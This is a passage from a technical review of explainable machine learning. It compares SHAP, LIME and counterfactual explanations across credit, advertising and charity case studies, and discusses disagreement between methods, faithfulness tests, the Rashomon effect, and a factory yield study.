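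These explanations compare applicants with the average borrower. That may suit an investor deciding whether to fund a loan, but it's a strange comparison for a 20-year-old seeking a tuition loan, since hardly anyone that age has a long credit history. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore tried another set of counterfactual values. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression on applicants the system would accept, predicting that feature from the other eleven. They then replaced the actual value with the predicted one.

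The explanations changed completely. Loans 1 and 4 now had one explanation each, an income below expectation, by about $32,600 for Loan 1 and about $32,900 for Loan 4. Income was also the only explanation for Loan 2, while Loan 3 had three explanations. Loans 1 and 4, which had seemed so different, now looked as alike as their SHAP weights had suggested, although the feature that explained both decisions was income, not the loan amount.

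Some features' weights even changed sign. The applicant for Loan 4 has one more credit line than the average borrower, which counted against approval, but one fewer than the regression predicts, which counted in favor.

The loan amount disappeared from every explanation because the regressions predicted it to within $123 on all four loans. Their accuracy is more likely due to the monthly instalment, which was one of the eleven predictors, than to similar applicants asking for similar amounts, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude. All the loans have the same duration and interest rate, so the instalment practically determines the loan amount, and the regression could recover almost any amount from it, however unusual. The two ends of the FICO range likewise predict each other, and their differences from the expected values were all zero.

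Replacing a feature's value with the average can produce an impossible case. For example, reducing the loan amount to the average while leaving the instalment high describes a loan that can't exist on these terms. SHAP users disagree about whether to replace features independently or condition on the other features because of this problem, and counterfactual explanations have it too.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that no single choice of values suits every purpose, and leave the choice to developers and people who know the field. For a manager deciding whether to keep buying a certain kind of data, for example, they suggest checking what a model built without that feature would have decided. This flexibility is useful, but it gives whoever picks the values a lot of influence over which reasons appear.

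### A marketing campaign and a charity's mailing list

The second case study tests what happens with thousands of features. An imaginary firm wants to advertise to Facebook users over 50 but doesn't know everyone's age, so it estimates age from the pages users have Liked. The data cover 587,745 Americans and 10,822 pages. The firm targets the 1% of users with the highest probability of being over 50, which in this sample means a probability above 41.1%.

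One user with 64 Likes had a probability of 42% but was actually 34 years old. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP on this decision five times, with 4,100 samples per run, and listed the three pages with the largest weights. Only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all five lists. The lists agreed once each run used eight times as many samples, which increased the time from 3 to 21 seconds. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second. It found that the firm wouldn't have targeted this user if any one of the Likes for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young and Leonard Cohen had been missing.

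This user was a favourable case for counterfactual explanations, because the predicted probability was less than one percentage point above the threshold and removing very little evidence would change the decision. SHAP's difficulty also comes partly from explaining the decision rather than the sum behind it. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted Likes and converts the sum into a probability. With no Likes as the baseline, the exact SHAP values for that sum are the model's weights for the pages the user Liked, so no sampling is necessary.

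The same problem appeared in a random sample of 500 targeted users. SHAP ran five times for each user, and the more pages a user had Liked, the less the five lists agreed. For users with the most Likes, usually only one page appeared in all five. The SHAP runs took about an hour in total, or about 12 minutes for one run per user, while finding one counterfactual explanation for every user took 15 seconds.

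In the same study, short explanations often included pages that few people know, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the cost function to give less popular pages a higher cost. For one user, the first explanation had consisted of two pages with 1,353 and 2,248 Likes. With the costs, it consisted of four pages that are much easier to recognise: Pink Floyd, "American Idol", "Dancing With The Stars" and "The Ellen DeGeneres Show".

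In the third case study, a veterans' charity decides which households to ask for donations by post. One XGBoost model predicts the probability that a household will give, and another predicts how much it would give. The system multiplies the two predictions and selects the 5% of households with the highest results. SHAP can explain each prediction separately, but for the example household, only one feature was among the top five for both, and neither list shows why the household was or wasn't selected.

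The counterfactual search treated the product as a score like any other and found six explanations. The household's average past gift is in all six, although it had a negative SHAP value for the predicted amount. A feature about male veterans had one of the larger SHAP values but is in none of them. This comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because the SHAP values were computed for two predictions, while the counterfactuals explain the decision. SHAP could have computed weights for the decision too, as it did for the loans.

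All three case studies use real data, and they show that weights can mislead about real decisions. They don't establish that weights usually mislead, because apart from the 500 Facebook users they examine only a handful of chosen cases.

### What can be said for weights

Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that this is not a criticism of SHAP, since nobody designed it to explain decisions. Some uses also depend on the score itself. For example, a lender who sets each borrower's interest rate by estimated risk has no threshold to explain. A firm that often changes its threshold may also want an explanation of the score, because it stays valid when the threshold changes.

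Weights also give one answer, while counterfactual explanations may give dozens. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, considers this a disadvantage because people prefer simple explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that simplicity doesn't make an explanation preferable if it fails to explain the decision, and that a cost function can put the most relevant explanation first. But that requires agreement about what is relevant. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, warn that different algorithms can explain the same decision differently, which creates ethical problems when the people concerned have conflicting interests.

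Numbers for each feature can also show the difference between "and" and "or". *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes two. Necessity is how often changing only a given feature reverses the decision, and sufficiency is the extent to which the decision stays the same when other features change but that one does not. These numbers would distinguish the two thresholds, whereas SHAP does not. "Casino" is necessary at 0.35, because removing it reverses the decision, and sufficient at 0.25, because the filter flags the page as long as the word is there.

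The two kinds of explanation are also closer than the dispute suggests. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, find three differences between them: SHAP usually explains the score rather than the decision, its weights must add up to a fixed total, and it grades the features, whereas a counterfactual only lists them. They then change both methods step by step until the two coincide. For SHAP, they replace the average baseline with a counterfactual case, and the score with the decision.

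Suppose such a counterfactual changes k features and needs every change, so restoring any one feature's original value brings back the original decision. Whatever order the features are restored in, the first gets all the credit. Each feature comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each has a weight of 1/k, and the weights add no information to the list of features.

Feature weights are more informative if the counterfactual changes features unnecessarily. In an example from Albini and colleagues, the decision is "yes" if x₁ is present together with either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄, and the counterfactual changes all four features and x₅. Counting changed features gives each of the five a share of 1/5. SHAP gives 7/12 to x₁, 3/12 to x₂, 1/12 each to x₃ and x₄, and nothing to x₅, which plays no role in the decision. This is an advantage over algorithms that change many features to make a counterfactual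 look realistic. It matters less for the definition that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use, which accepts {x₁} as an explanation and excludes any set containing x₅.

### LIME-C and SHAP-C

A developer can also use the weights to decide where to look for a counterfactual explanation. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, built two hybrids on this idea, LIME-C and SHAP-C. Both work in the same way:

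1. Run LIME or SHAP on the classifier's score and rank the features by weight.
2. Remove the feature at the top and check whether the class changes.
3. If it doesn't, remove the next feature as well, and continue down the list until it does.

On the gambling page with a threshold of 0.25, SHAP-C removes "casino", which leaves a score of 0.3, and then "bonus", which leaves 0.2. It correctly returns {casino, bonus}. With the first formula of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, it removes A₃ first because A₃ has the largest weight, but the decision changes only after it has also removed A₁ and A₂. Its explanation therefore wrongly includes A₃, which is irrelevant. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that a large weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to belong to a counterfactual explanation, and offer the ranking only as a rule of thumb.

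A rule of thumb can still save a lot of time. A model had classified one film viewer as male from 34 films, and trying every combination took almost two hours to find that six of them had to be removed to change the classification. An earlier version of the comparison, *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), tested the hybrids and SEDC on three text data sets and ten of behaviour, such as film viewing and Facebook Likes. It limited explanations to 30 features, and SEDC stopped at the first explanation it found or after 50 rounds.

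| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases explained, linear models | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Cases explained, non-linear models | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Range of computing times | 0–212 seconds | 0–9 seconds | 0–9 seconds |

SEDC had the shortest median time on almost every data set, but it was slow when an explanation needed many features. It also failed more often on non-linear models. When removing single features leaves the score unchanged, as with "casino" and "poker" earlier, SEDC may use up its 50 rounds. LIME and SHAP remove many features at once when they sample, so they can still detect which ones matter.

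The hybrids, LIME-C and SHAP-C, also had weaknesses. On a very unbalanced fraud dataset, SHAP-C explained only 75% of cases with the non-linear model, because all its weights were zero for cases with more than 12 features present. Raising the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 solved this. On dating-site data, again with a non-linear model, the median explanation had 2 features with SEDC, but about 4 with LIME-C and 5 with SHAP-C.

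These results qualify the case against weights. For non-linear models, SHAP-C's explanations had the same median length as SEDC's on 10 of the 13 data sets, so features with large weights for the score were usually good candidates for changing the decision. But the hybrids also use the classifier to check that the class changes, which a person who sees only the weights cannot do.

Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, combines SHAP and counterfactuals differently. A user asks why a case belongs to one class and not another, and the program changes only the features whose SHAP values count against the desired class, copying their new values from similar cases. It would never change a feature with a weight of zero, even if changing that feature alone could reverse the decision. The paper reports how many counterfactuals the program generates and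 how many are already in the data, but these counts are little evidence of whether the counterfactuals are good explanations. In the paper's iris example, the first counterfactual listed is identical to the original flower.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Two later studies looked at what readers can infer from weights. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used a counterfactual-reasoning task based on work by Kumar and colleagues. It trained a program to do the task using different explanations, then gave the task to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

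| Explanation | Program's accuracy after 4 examples | Program's accuracy after 1,000 examples | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

People using SHAP did no better than guessing. But LIME also produces weights, so weights alone can't explain the failure. LIME's weights measure how the prediction changes when the case changes slightly, which is presumably closer to what the task required than SHAP's comparison with the average.

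*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found a more even result when people tried to predict a model's behaviour from LIME or SHAP charts. People using LIME charts did better on a question about a single feature, while those using SHAP charts did better on another question. People using SHAP charts had trouble finding the value at which a feature began to raise the probability of a class.

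Neither comparison included counterfactual explanations, so neither tests the central claim of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who themselves call for user studies. A direct test would show people the same decisions with one of four aids: weights for the score, weights for the decision, a single counterfactual explanation, or the full list. Participants would then predict the system's decisions on altered versions of each case. The alterations should include changes that appear in no explanation, because a test limited to the listed changes would favour counterfactual explanations.

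Researchers could also test this without participants by counting, over thousands of decisions by models in actual use, how often the feature with the largest weight appears in no counterfactual explanation, and how often a feature with almost no weight appears in one. They would have to repeat the count with several choices of counterfactual value, because in the Lending Club study, switching from average values to predicted ones alone removed the loan amount from every explanation.

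## Do the methods agree, and are their explanations faithful to the model?

Two explanations of the same loan refusal can differ because a method gives different answers when rerun, or because two methods define importance differently. Neither difference shows which explanation, if any, describes the model correctly. Stability is how consistently a method repeats its answer, agreement is how closely the answers of different methods match, and faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A program that always answers "income" is perfectly stable and agrees with any copy of itself, but it is unfaithful to every model that ignores income.

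### Stability

LIME's weights vary between runs because of sampling noise, but an explanation can also change when the input changes slightly. Galinkin reports that explanations from perturbation methods, such as LIME, were less consistent under such changes than those from gradient methods.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure stability with an index between 0 and 1:

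ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

Here Δ(x) is the average distance between the explanation of case x and the explanations after small, harmless changes, such as noise in the input, a redundant feature, an update to the model, or a gradual shift in the data. Suppose the gambling page's words have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and a little noise always changes these to 0.43, 0.26 and 0.1. The straight-line distance between the two explanations is 0.05, so the index is 0.95. If the filter gave its scores as percentages, the distance would be 5 and the index 0.17. Comparing two models therefore requires a common scale or a distance that ignores scale.

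The index's mathematical guarantees assume that explanations change smoothly as the case changes. But a decision tree's score can jump when income passes a threshold, so a faithful explanation of the tree may have to change abruptly too.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't measure faithfulness. The broken program would score a perfect 1. They report high scores for mutual information and a similar statistic, which measure how strongly features and output are related across a whole data set. They say these statistics don't explain single cases. Changing one case should therefore have little effect on them.

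Their rule for redundant features is also debatable. Suppose a model uses the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit equally, and SHAP gives each a weight of 0.2. The test drops one of these weights and compares the remaining 0.2 with the 0.4 that a single temperature feature would get, so it counts SHAP's equal split as a failure. Adding the two weights, as Aas and colleagues proposed for dependent features, would give 0.4 with either one or two temperature features.

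### Agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said the weights weren't comparable across methods. They compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

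Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

For example, two methods might explain the same loan decision like this:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (for) | income (against) |
| 2 | debts (against) | savings (for) |
| 3 | age (for) | debts (against) |
| 4 | savings (for) | age (for) |

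With k = 3, both lists contain income and debts, so feature agreement is 2/3. The other measures give different results:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same direction | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all four features, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
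| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding feature's value. They took enough samples for the weights to converge, so sampling noise can explain little of the disagreement.

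For a neural network trained on 4,937 defendants from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German loan applications, which had 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. On news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. But on photographs divided into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

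These figures are hard to judge without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. The COMPAS comparison used the top five of seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71 and an average rank agreement of 0.14. The news sentences averaged about 44 words, and for the top 11 words, random lists would have a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. High feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree, and low rank agreement on text may still be better than chance.

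### What data scientists did about conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and firms pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0% of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

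None of these reasons involves checking the model. Matching intuition is a particularly risky criterion when looking for flaws, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should look odd.

In Krishna and colleagues' study, 14 participants had encountered disagreement between explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules to resolve it, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The 86% reported as using arbitrary rules or having no solution are therefore 12 of these 14 people.

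*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that their explanations agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This may give a firm a model that is easier to work with. But the training changes the model, so it can't show which explanation of the original model was right.

### Testing faithfulness without a known truth

A common way to test faithfulness is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how far the score falls. This test can be inconclusive because its result can depend on how many features are deleted. For example, when the filter that counts "casino or poker" once scores a page with "casino", "poker" and "bonus", SHAP gives the words 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, with an empty page as the baseline. Deleting "casino" alone leaves the score unchanged, while deleting "bonus" lowers it by 0.1, so a test that deletes one word counts against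 SHAP's ranking. Deleting both "casino" and "poker" lowers the score by 0.5, more than deleting any other pair would, so a test that deletes two words supports the ranking.

Another test, Remove and Retrain, retrains the model without the top features. This avoids running the original model on strange, incomplete cases, but it measures how well a new model can do without those features, and the new model may rely on features that the original ignored. Krishna and colleagues also point out that an outside auditor often can't retrain the model.

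The clearest tests use models whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, limited classifiers to ten words per review. But a method that works on such models may fail on the complex ones that people need explained. Even when a model's formula is known, we can judge an explanation only after deciding what it should reveal about that formula.

### One weight for opposite behaviours

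In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked how a model's output changes when one feature changes a little. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise her score, or a developer whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, called local accuracy in SHAP, means that the weights and the baseline average add up to the score. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own function.

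Three hypothetical models use only income. The applicant earns $40,000. In the background data, half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $30,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **$40,000 (applicant)** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $50,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $60,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Background average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
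| SHAP weight of income | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Earning $10,000 more would raise her score under Model A and lower it under Model B, but income has the same weight in both. Models A and C behave identically between $30,000 and $60,000, but their weights differ, and Model C's is zero even though every extra dollar raises the score. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials for inferring from Shapley values near zero that a rule had no effect on survival.

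By the theorem, such pairs exist for any two local behaviours that a user wants to tell apart. For any rule that infers the behaviour from the weight, the worst-case chance of recognising a model like A and the worst-case chance of recognising one like B add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem assumes that features take many values, that some background cases lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a wide range of piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can be.

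This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real models behave like Model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and took 20 test cases from each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, recorded the effect on the output, and checked whether the weights predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing almost everywhere. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

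The test of direction was somewhat unfair to SHAP because it used only the weight and ignored whether the feature's value was above or below average. In a linear model, a below-average value reverses the sign of the SHAP weight, and dividing the weight by the value minus the average would recover the direction exactly. This correction doesn't help in the example of Models A and B, where the applicant and the background are the same.

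Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. One run with an income of $50,000 shows whether that income would raise the applicant's score. Testing many features at once takes more runs. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect at least 90% of the time, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change.

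Another remedy is to give weights to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary weights can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that weights for groups can avoid this. On the original gambling page, "casino" and "bonus" together would get 0.7, which is how much the score falls when both are removed.

### What an explanation rules out

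Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, test whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction. They start with all the models that might have produced the prediction, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative only if ruling out the other models leaves a less complex set, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels.

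| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | Its slope and curvature are small |
| Counterfactual | Any smooth function | Its score can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP values or anchors | Any decision tree | The tree is shallow |

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of $40,000, and that the model approves scores of at least 0.5. If she knows only that the model is a smooth function, an income of $41,000 might still lead to a refusal. If she also knows that the score can't change by more than 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, she can conclude that $41,000 would score at least 0.49. A developer could provide such a limit, or guarantee that the explanation also holds for similar cases.

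Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single cases can't reveal how an arbitrarily complex model behaves. This is a strong objection to auditing a model with a few such explanations. The objection is weaker for the applicant, who still learns that $40,000 would have been enough, even though the explanation isn't informative in the sense Günther and colleagues use.

### Different questions, different answers

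Methods may disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 3A + B, and the case has A = 0.1 and B = 2. The gradient gives A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, because the score responds more strongly to a change in A. Gradient × input gives them 0.3 and 2, because B contributes more to this score. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, even though both are exactly right.

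Krishna and colleagues' results fit this reply well. On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at nearby points, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input's distance from a baseline. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. They disagreed even on logistic regression. In that model, converting the weighted sum of features into a probability multiplies all of a method's weights by the same factor, which can't change their order, so the disagreement among the gradient methods must come almost entirely from their definitions.

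The reply is harder to test on more complex models. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed far more on image segments than on text, although neither method's definition changed. The models, number of features and settings differed between the two, and Krishna and colleagues didn't separate their effects.

Methods with nearly the same purpose can also disagree. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists eight counterfactual explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit data set. SEDC changes only the bank-account feature. DiCE, which generates varied counterfactuals, changes only the applicant's other investments. One version of NICE changes four features, and another tool changes all fourteen. Each change would have reversed the refusal, so the explanations don't contradict one another. They differ because the algorithms use different criteria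 for what counts as a small or realistic change.

### The issuer's choice

This gives whoever issues an explanation considerable freedom. Goethals and colleagues point out that a bank can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it likes the result. Each explanation may be technically correct, yet the bank can select one that hides its reliance on a sensitive feature, avoids blame or brings in money. An employer could tell rejected applicants that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and advertise a Python course beside the explanation. It could also suggest easy changes to applicants it prefers and nearly impossible ones to others.

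An applicant who receives several explanations may benefit from the variety, as a developer does. Variety is dangerous when the issuer's interests conflict with the applicant's and only the issuer sees all the explanations.

Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, and independent auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require firms to disclose their method and settings. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues favour standard, reproducible procedures fixed in advance, because they found that auditors have great difficulty detecting cherry-picking afterwards (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026). A standard method wouldn't by itself stop a dishonest developer from building a model that misleads LIME or SHAP.

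### How to separate the causes

Researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement arises because the methods' weights measure different quantities by converting the weights to a common quantity. For example, they could divide each integrated-gradients weight by the feature's difference from its baseline value and compare the result with the gradient. On logistic regression, the two rankings should then match. Any remaining disagreement on a neural network would come from curved feature effects, interactions between features, or errors in estimating the weights. Running each method several times on the same case would show how much was noise.

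A test of faithfulness would have to fix a question, such as whether 10% more income would raise the score, before choosing the method. Researchers could find the true answer by running the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues did, but should let users of SHAP take account of the baseline. They could then compare LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and direct queries, giving each the same number of model runs. The test should cover many models in use, because a worst-case theorem can't show how often an explanation would mislead a bank's staff.

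## Can an explanation of a model be read as a finding about the world?

A SHAP explanation can describe a model exactly and still mislead someone who wants to know why borrowers default. The model is trained to predict, and a feature that is merely correlated with a cause can predict as well as the cause itself.

Suppose heavy debt raises a borrower's chance of default from 10% to 50%, while owning many credit cards makes no difference. In the bank's records, half of the borrowers have heavy debt, and the same half have many cards. With each feature written as 1 or 0, all four of these models make identical predictions for every borrower on record:

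| Model | SHAP weight of debt | SHAP weight of cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.4 debt | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 + 0.4 cards | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 + 0.2 debt + 0.2 cards | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 + 0.6 debt − 0.2 cards | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The weights are for a borrower with heavy debt and many cards, and were calculated by filling in unknown features independently of the known ones. Every row describes its model accurately, but only the first also describes borrowers accurately. A reader could take the last row to mean that credit cards protect people from default. Conditioning on the known features instead would give the cards half the total weight under all four models.

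### What business researchers do with SHAP and LIME

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies and found that about 42.5% read SHAP or LIME output as evidence about the data. In leading journals the share was 16.1% (nine of 56 studies), which implies about 54% (68 of 125) in the rest. The review counted studies that read explanations this way, and some of their conclusions may well be true.

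To find out how risky the practice is, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 81 data sets, so they knew each feature's true effect on the outcome. They compared these effects with the explanations from SHAP and LIME. Direction alignment measures whether an explanation gives the correct sign for a feature's effect, and strength alignment measures whether it gives the correct relative sizes of the effects. In the table above, the model that splits the credit equally has the right direction for debt but the wrong strengths, since debt should get all the credit and cards none.

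(The sign of a single SHAP value isn't enough to judge direction, as the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues showed. A researcher has to check whether the SHAP values rise or fall as the feature itself rises.)

Neither explainer was a reliable guide to the true effects. Correlation between features made alignment worse, as the debt example would suggest, because it gives a model several ways to reach the same prediction. Accuracy improved alignment, and Ragodos and colleagues treat it as necessary because a model that predicts badly hasn't learned how the features relate to the outcome, so an explanation of it can reveal that relation only by luck. But accuracy is not sufficient, since the four models of default are equally accurate and three of them would mislead a researcher.

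### Many good models

This is the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman named in 2001 after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on his paper, stresses that the equally good models can process the data in substantially different ways. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines a Rashomon set as the models whose loss, or total error, stays below a threshold. If f* is the best model in a family F, and L is the loss, one can write the set as

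R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is how much worse than the best a model may be. All four models of default belong to this set even when ε is zero.

Business data is likely to allow many models of about equal accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports a proof, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce many such models, and customers' decisions to cancel subscriptions are very noisy. Having many good models helps someone like Rudin, who is looking for a readable one, but a researcher who explains only one model may publish a result that another equally accurate model wouldn't support.

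Ragodos and colleagues use the effect as a diagnostic. The researcher trains several equally accurate models, explains each one, and checks whether the explanations agree. If they disagree, as the four rows of the table do, the data don't determine which feature matters, and no single explanation should be reported as a finding.

Agreement between explanations is harder to interpret. If the bank never recorded debt, every accurate model would have to rely on cards, so the explanations would agree perfectly and all be wrong about the cause. Whether explanations agree also depends on which models the researcher tries and on the choice of ε. A strict threshold may leave only near-copies of one model.

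*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that averaging over the models may only replace ambiguity among models with ambiguity among combinations of them, since many combinations can fit equally well too. The simulation evidence on averaging is unclear, because the main text and the appendix of Ragodos and colleagues' paper contradict each other on whether it improves SHAP's direction alignment.

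### The case for SHAP as a research instrument

Researchers who use SHAP this way have a serious argument. The usual alternative is linear regression, which assumes that effects are straight lines and that features don't interact, unless someone adds the right terms in advance. When those assumptions are false, its coefficients describe the world badly too. Regression also can't separate a cause from a feature that is only correlated with it if the cause is missing from the data. If debt were left out, for example, regression would give cards a large and highly significant coefficient.

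Statisticians were also using Shapley's averaging in regression long before SHAP. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces the practice to a 1980 book by Lindeman and colleagues. The players are the regression's features, and the total to divide is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression accounts for. Each feature's portion is the amount it adds to R², averaged over all orders of adding the features.

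Even in a linear regression, a feature can get a large importance score without affecting the outcome. Suppose only x₁ affects the outcome and accounts for 36% of its variance, while x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Then x₂ accounts for 0.8² × 36%, or about 23%, of the variance when it is used alone, but adds nothing when it is included after x₁. Averaged over the two orders, its contribution is about 11.5 percentage points out of 36, almost a third of the total. Given enough data, the regression's coefficient for x₂ would be close to zero.

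A more ambitious proposal is Shapley regression, which Joseph set out in *From interpretability to inference* (2019). It aims to give a black-box model something like the significance tests of ordinary regression:

1. Train a model and compute the SHAP value φₖ of every feature k for every case.
2. Fit a linear regression of the real outcome on these values: y = β₀ + β₁φ₁ + … + βₘφₘ + error.
3. Test whether each βₖ is above zero.

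A feature's coefficient should be close to 1 if the model has learned its contribution well. A negative coefficient indicates that the model has learned poorly from that feature. When applied to a linear model, the procedure reproduces that model, so it extends ordinary regression. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025) uses it to study inflation. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression* (2025) has a similar aim and combines Shapley values with tree ensembles and Bayesian regression.

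This improves on reading a SHAP chart because it checks the model's weights against what happened, but it still can't identify the cause. In the model that uses only cards, the SHAP value for cards is 0.2 for people with many cards and −0.2 for the rest, and their default rates are 50% and 10%. The outcome rises by 0.4 when the SHAP value rises by 0.4, so the coefficient is 1, and with enough borrowers cards will be significant in the test. Joseph also warns that the coefficients don't show the direction or size of a feature's contribution, which a researcher has to read off the SHAP values.

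One advantage of ordinary regression in this example is that it would fail visibly if given both debt and cards, because it can't compute separate coefficients for two identical features. If they were only nearly identical, the margins of error would be very wide. SHAP returns a definite number for each feature without any warning.

### Defective chips

The best evidence for SHAP as a research instrument comes from *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022), a study conducted with Hitachi ABB at its power semiconductor factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. A transistor chip there goes through 200 processes, and its quality is known only from the electrical tests at the end. The data covered 1,197 production batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements per batch. The outcome was the yield, the share of chips that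 passed, which the company rescaled so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best scored 100.

Senoner and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 957 of the batches and computed SHAP values for all of them. For each measurement, they averaged the absolute SHAP values, then added up these averages within each process. Process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, had the highest total at 4.18, followed by process 166, an etching step, at 2.30. The total was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes.

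The engineers couldn't set the measured values directly, but they suspected the values depended on which machine did the work. So Senoner and colleagues averaged each process's SHAP values by machine. In both processes, some machines were associated with much lower predicted yields than others, and the recommendation based on the model was to use one particular machine for each step.

They first checked this on the 240 batches that the model hadn't been trained on. Batches that had gone through both recommended machines yielded 22.7 units more than the others. But those batches may have differed in other ways, so the company ran an experiment. It divided 24 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) from a new batch into four groups of six and treated them identically except in the two processes.

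| Machine for implantation | Machine for etching | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

The "worst" machine is the one with the lowest average SHAP total. Afterwards, the company's experts could suggest why these machines did poorly. The poor implantation machines were prone to particles that ruin chips, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers.

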